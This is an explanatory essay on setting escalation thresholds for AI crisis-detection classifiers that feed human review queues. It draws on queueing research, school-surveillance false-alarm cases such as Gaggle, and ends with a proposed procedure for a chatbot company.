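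Reviewers don't know who is in danger until they have read the conversation. Argon and Ziya (2009), in *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities*, studied how to prioritize customers when a signal gives only the probability that each one belongs to the more important type. If harm grows steadily with waiting time, serving the customer with the highest signal first works better than dividing customers into any fixed number of priority classes. But in simulations where each minute of waiting did more harm than the last, ranking purely by signal performed poorly, while two classes worked well. A likely reason is that customers with a low signal keep being overtaken while the harm of their wait accelerates. A crisis team should therefore rank conversations by waiting time as well as by signal.

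*Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) shows how to combine the two when the software's labels are often wrong. For each label, it uses the average harm of delay across the conversations that actually receive that label. Suppose delay is 20 times as harmful in an emergency as in a harmless conversation. If one in five conversations labelled "urgent" is an emergency, the average for that label is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1, or 4.8. If 3% of those labelled "ordinary" are emergencies, their average is about 1.6. If all conversations take equally long to review and the harm per minute grows in proportion to the wait, reviewers should take an ordinary conversation first once it has waited about three times as long as the oldest urgent one. Reviewers who took the labels at face value would not take it first until it had waited 20 times as long as the urgent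 one.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in a simulated moderation queue with real online comments. It closed about 30% of the gap in delay costs between a rule that treated the classifier's labels as correct and one that used the true labels. Delay costs also differed by as much as 15% to 20% between classifiers of similar accuracy, depending on which comments they misclassified.

A chatbot company may have separate detectors for suicide, medical emergencies and violence, all feeding one queue. Radiology departments face a similar problem with software that moves suspicious scans up the queue. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration modelled this problem in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. The software sped up diagnosis of the conditions it looked for, but could substantially delay diagnosis of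 other urgent ones. Ranking the flagged conditions by urgency, instead of giving them all the same priority, generally shortened the wait for the top one but lengthened it for the rest. If a chatbot company builds a good suicide detector but no stroke detector, users with stroke symptoms may wait longer than before.

### Adding delay to the rule

The cost-ratio rule can take account of the queue. Let *D* be the harm that one more flag does by delaying everyone else, measured in false alarms. Escalating then costs 1 − *p* + *D*, and the rule becomes

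*p* > (1 + *D*) / (1 + *R*)

In the invented service, reviewers using the looser threshold reach 5.5 of the 18 flagged emergencies too late. If being late is as bad as a miss, the harm from delay is 110 units. Dividing that by the 24 added flags that caused the delay gives a *D* of about 4.6 and a threshold of about 27%. The added flags have only an 8.3% average chance of being emergencies, so they are not worth reviewing in order of arrival. When reviewers are idle, *D* is close to zero and the threshold returns to 4.8%.

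Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, apply this idea to social media. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023. Platforms typically send a post to a person if its score lies between two fixed cut-offs, regardless of how long the queue is. Lykouris and Weng instead propose reviewing a post only if the expected harm from leaving the software's decision in place exceeds the delay the review would add, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their model, the avoidable loss from this rule grows at most with the square root of the longest time a post stays relevant, whereas it can grow in direct proportion to that time if software decides alone or people review everything.

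In content moderation, software can remove an obviously harmful post by itself, so reviewers are most useful for borderline ones. But in a crisis, the most obvious cases are also the most likely to need a phone call from a person, so reviewers who concentrated on borderline scores would neglect those cases.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) proves that in a similar model the best threshold rises as the backlog grows and falls when the software becomes less reliable, since people then need to check more of its decisions. It also identifies a limit beyond which no threshold can keep the service both safe and stable. A company that reaches this limit has to hire more people or accept more risk.

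The advice to lower the threshold when software is unreliable depends on someone knowing how it has become unreliable. Lowering the threshold is sensible if a classifier has started missing emergencies, but if a faulty update has raised every score, doing so would flood the reviewers with even more harmless chats.

Reviewers may also adjust to a backlog without being told to. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models people who check an AI's work while other tasks pile up. As the backlog grows, their best strategy is to check only the riskier outputs and spend less time on each. This is a mathematical result about rational reviewers, not an observation of real ones. Still, if a manager refuses to raise the official threshold during a surge, tired staff may raise it themselves without recording how.

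### False alarms in schools

American schools have for years used software that scans students' writing for signs of suicide and violence. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell it. Ten reported using AI to flag students' activity, but only six reported having a human review team.

The best public figures on false alarms come from an Associated Press investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). Gaggle, one of the AI monitoring programs, alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework. They also said the technology had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

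If a false alarm takes only a few minutes to read, this is a good result, much better than the 20 false alarms that Cerebral's staff would have tolerated for each additional crisis caught. But in Lawrence a false alarm could also send students to the principal's office, as happened when Gaggle wrongly flagged a photography class for sharing nude pictures. In Tennessee, a false alarm from Gaggle led police to arrest a 13-year-old girl the same morning she made an offensive joke in an online chat with classmates. According to her mother, she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so a threshold meant to prompt a conversation with a teacher became, in effect, a threshold for arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the software as intended.

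The same investigation reports that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Many of the alerts may have been serious, or the police may have been quick to use their powers. An essay in Time points out that no study had followed up flagged students to see whether they were at risk, or looked for at-risk students the software missed. The Lawrence figures have the same gap, since they include the number of alerts officials dismissed but not the number of crises Gaggle missed.

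A low threshold can also flag a large share of a population. Gaggle alerts flagged nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrollment, within a year in a Vancouver, Washington, school district, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a newspaper investigation reposted by Value the Markets. At one arts school, about one in four students were flagged, perhaps because students there write more fiction. A counsellor quoted in the article liked even the mild alerts because they gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know.

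Too many alerts may also cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or less carefully because many earlier alarms were false. Education Week (2022) reports a warning that repeated lockdowns over minor incidents can become routine and weaken staff's readiness for a real emergency. It also says that before the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the app that announced lockdowns did not give the reason for them. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes a school whose detector mistook everyday objects for guns so often that the school switched it off, leaving it unable to detect real guns.

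These are opinions and single incidents, so they can't show how quickly attention declines as false alarms increase. But even a moderate decline would matter. If reviewers in the invented service recognised 95% of emergencies among 36 flags an hour but only 84% among 60, the looser threshold would have no advantage, even if they reviewed every flag immediately.

Cancelling a false alarm also works only if the responders hear about it. In October 2025 a gun detector at a high school in Baltimore County mistook a student's bag of crisps for a weapon. Officials cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but armed police came anyway, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*. One student later said he had wondered whether he was about to die (quoted by Brookings). A reviewer who withdraws a request for a police visit should therefore get confirmation from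 the dispatcher.

### A procedure for a chatbot company

The Tennessee arrest is a good argument for giving each action its own threshold. The ratios and deadlines in the table below are invented. The minimum risk applies to the software's calibrated score for the first three actions, and to the judgement of a reviewer who has read the conversation for the last two.

| Action | Cost ratio *R* | Minimum risk | Deadline | Fallback |
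|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a crisis number | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2 seconds | A fixed rule shows it |
| Ask directly about safety | 200 | 0.5% | The next reply | The app shows a scripted question |
| Send to a reviewer | 20 | 4.8%, or higher when there is a queue | 10 minutes to open | The flag goes to a second team with spare staff |
| Notify a named contact | 9 | 10% | 10 minutes | The notice goes out if the user agreed to this in advance |
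| Call emergency services | 4 | 20% | 5 minutes after opening | A supervisor takes over, and the chatbot keeps urging the user to call |

To set the ratios, a company could put Cerebral's question to a wider group that includes people who have been suicidal and people who have had a mistaken police visit. It should ask about each action separately, because people will answer "How many families would you alarm for nothing to warn one in time?" differently from a question about reading messages.

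The deadlines follow an idea in *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents. Every handover to a person must include a limit on how long the decision can wait, and the system refuses the action if the queue is longer than that. Refusal is a safe default for payments by an agent, but in a crisis doing nothing may be the most dangerous option, so each action needs its own fallback.

Next the company has to convert each minimum risk into a classifier score. It should use recent live conversations for this, because training sets usually contain a larger share of crises. It should repeat the conversion whenever the classifier or the chatbot changes. For human review, it should then calculate or simulate the queue for each shift and language, and choose the threshold at which reviewers reach the most true emergencies in time. A night team of eight will usually need a higher threshold than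 a day team of sixteen, unless it also gets far fewer flags.

The company needs to write rules for surges beforehand. When the oldest unopened flag passes its deadline, the threshold for human review could rise automatically until the queue recovers. In the invented service, a 50% rise in conversations would produce 90 flags an hour at the looser threshold, which is too many for thirteen reviewers, but only 54 at the stricter one. The thresholds for showing a crisis number and asking about safety should not change, since neither action uses a reviewer's time. Users who fall between the two review thresholds would still see the number and be asked about their safety.

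Reviewers need only a small random sample to check whether a surge is real. If about 30% of flags usually turn out to be emergencies, a sample of 30 should contain about nine. Two or fewer would occur by chance in only about one in 500 samples, so that result would suggest a software fault. At two minutes a flag, three reviewers could read the sample in 20 minutes.

Finally, someone has to read conversations that the software did not flag. If Cerebral had read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged messages and found no crisis, it could have been 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged messages was a crisis. That would mean it caught roughly 540 crises in the month and missed at most about 100, a sensitivity of at least 84%. The check would have taken 25 hours at half a minute a message.

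A very large chatbot company would learn much less from the same sample, since one in 1,000 of 1.2 billion weekly users is 1.2 million people. Such a company should take most of its sample from conversations that scored just below the threshold or that a different model flags. It should take a smaller part at random from the rest, because both models may miss the same problems.

Sampling also improves the classifier, which otherwise learns only from conversations it has already flagged. Lykouris and Weng reserve a place at the front of the queue for one uncertain post at a time so the software can learn from it. A crisis team shouldn't put a sample ahead of a person in danger, but it can read samples when reviewers are idle. With the strict threshold, the thirteen reviewers are free for 45% of their shift. At two minutes per conversation, they could read up to 170 unflagged conversations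 an hour and stop whenever a flag arrives.
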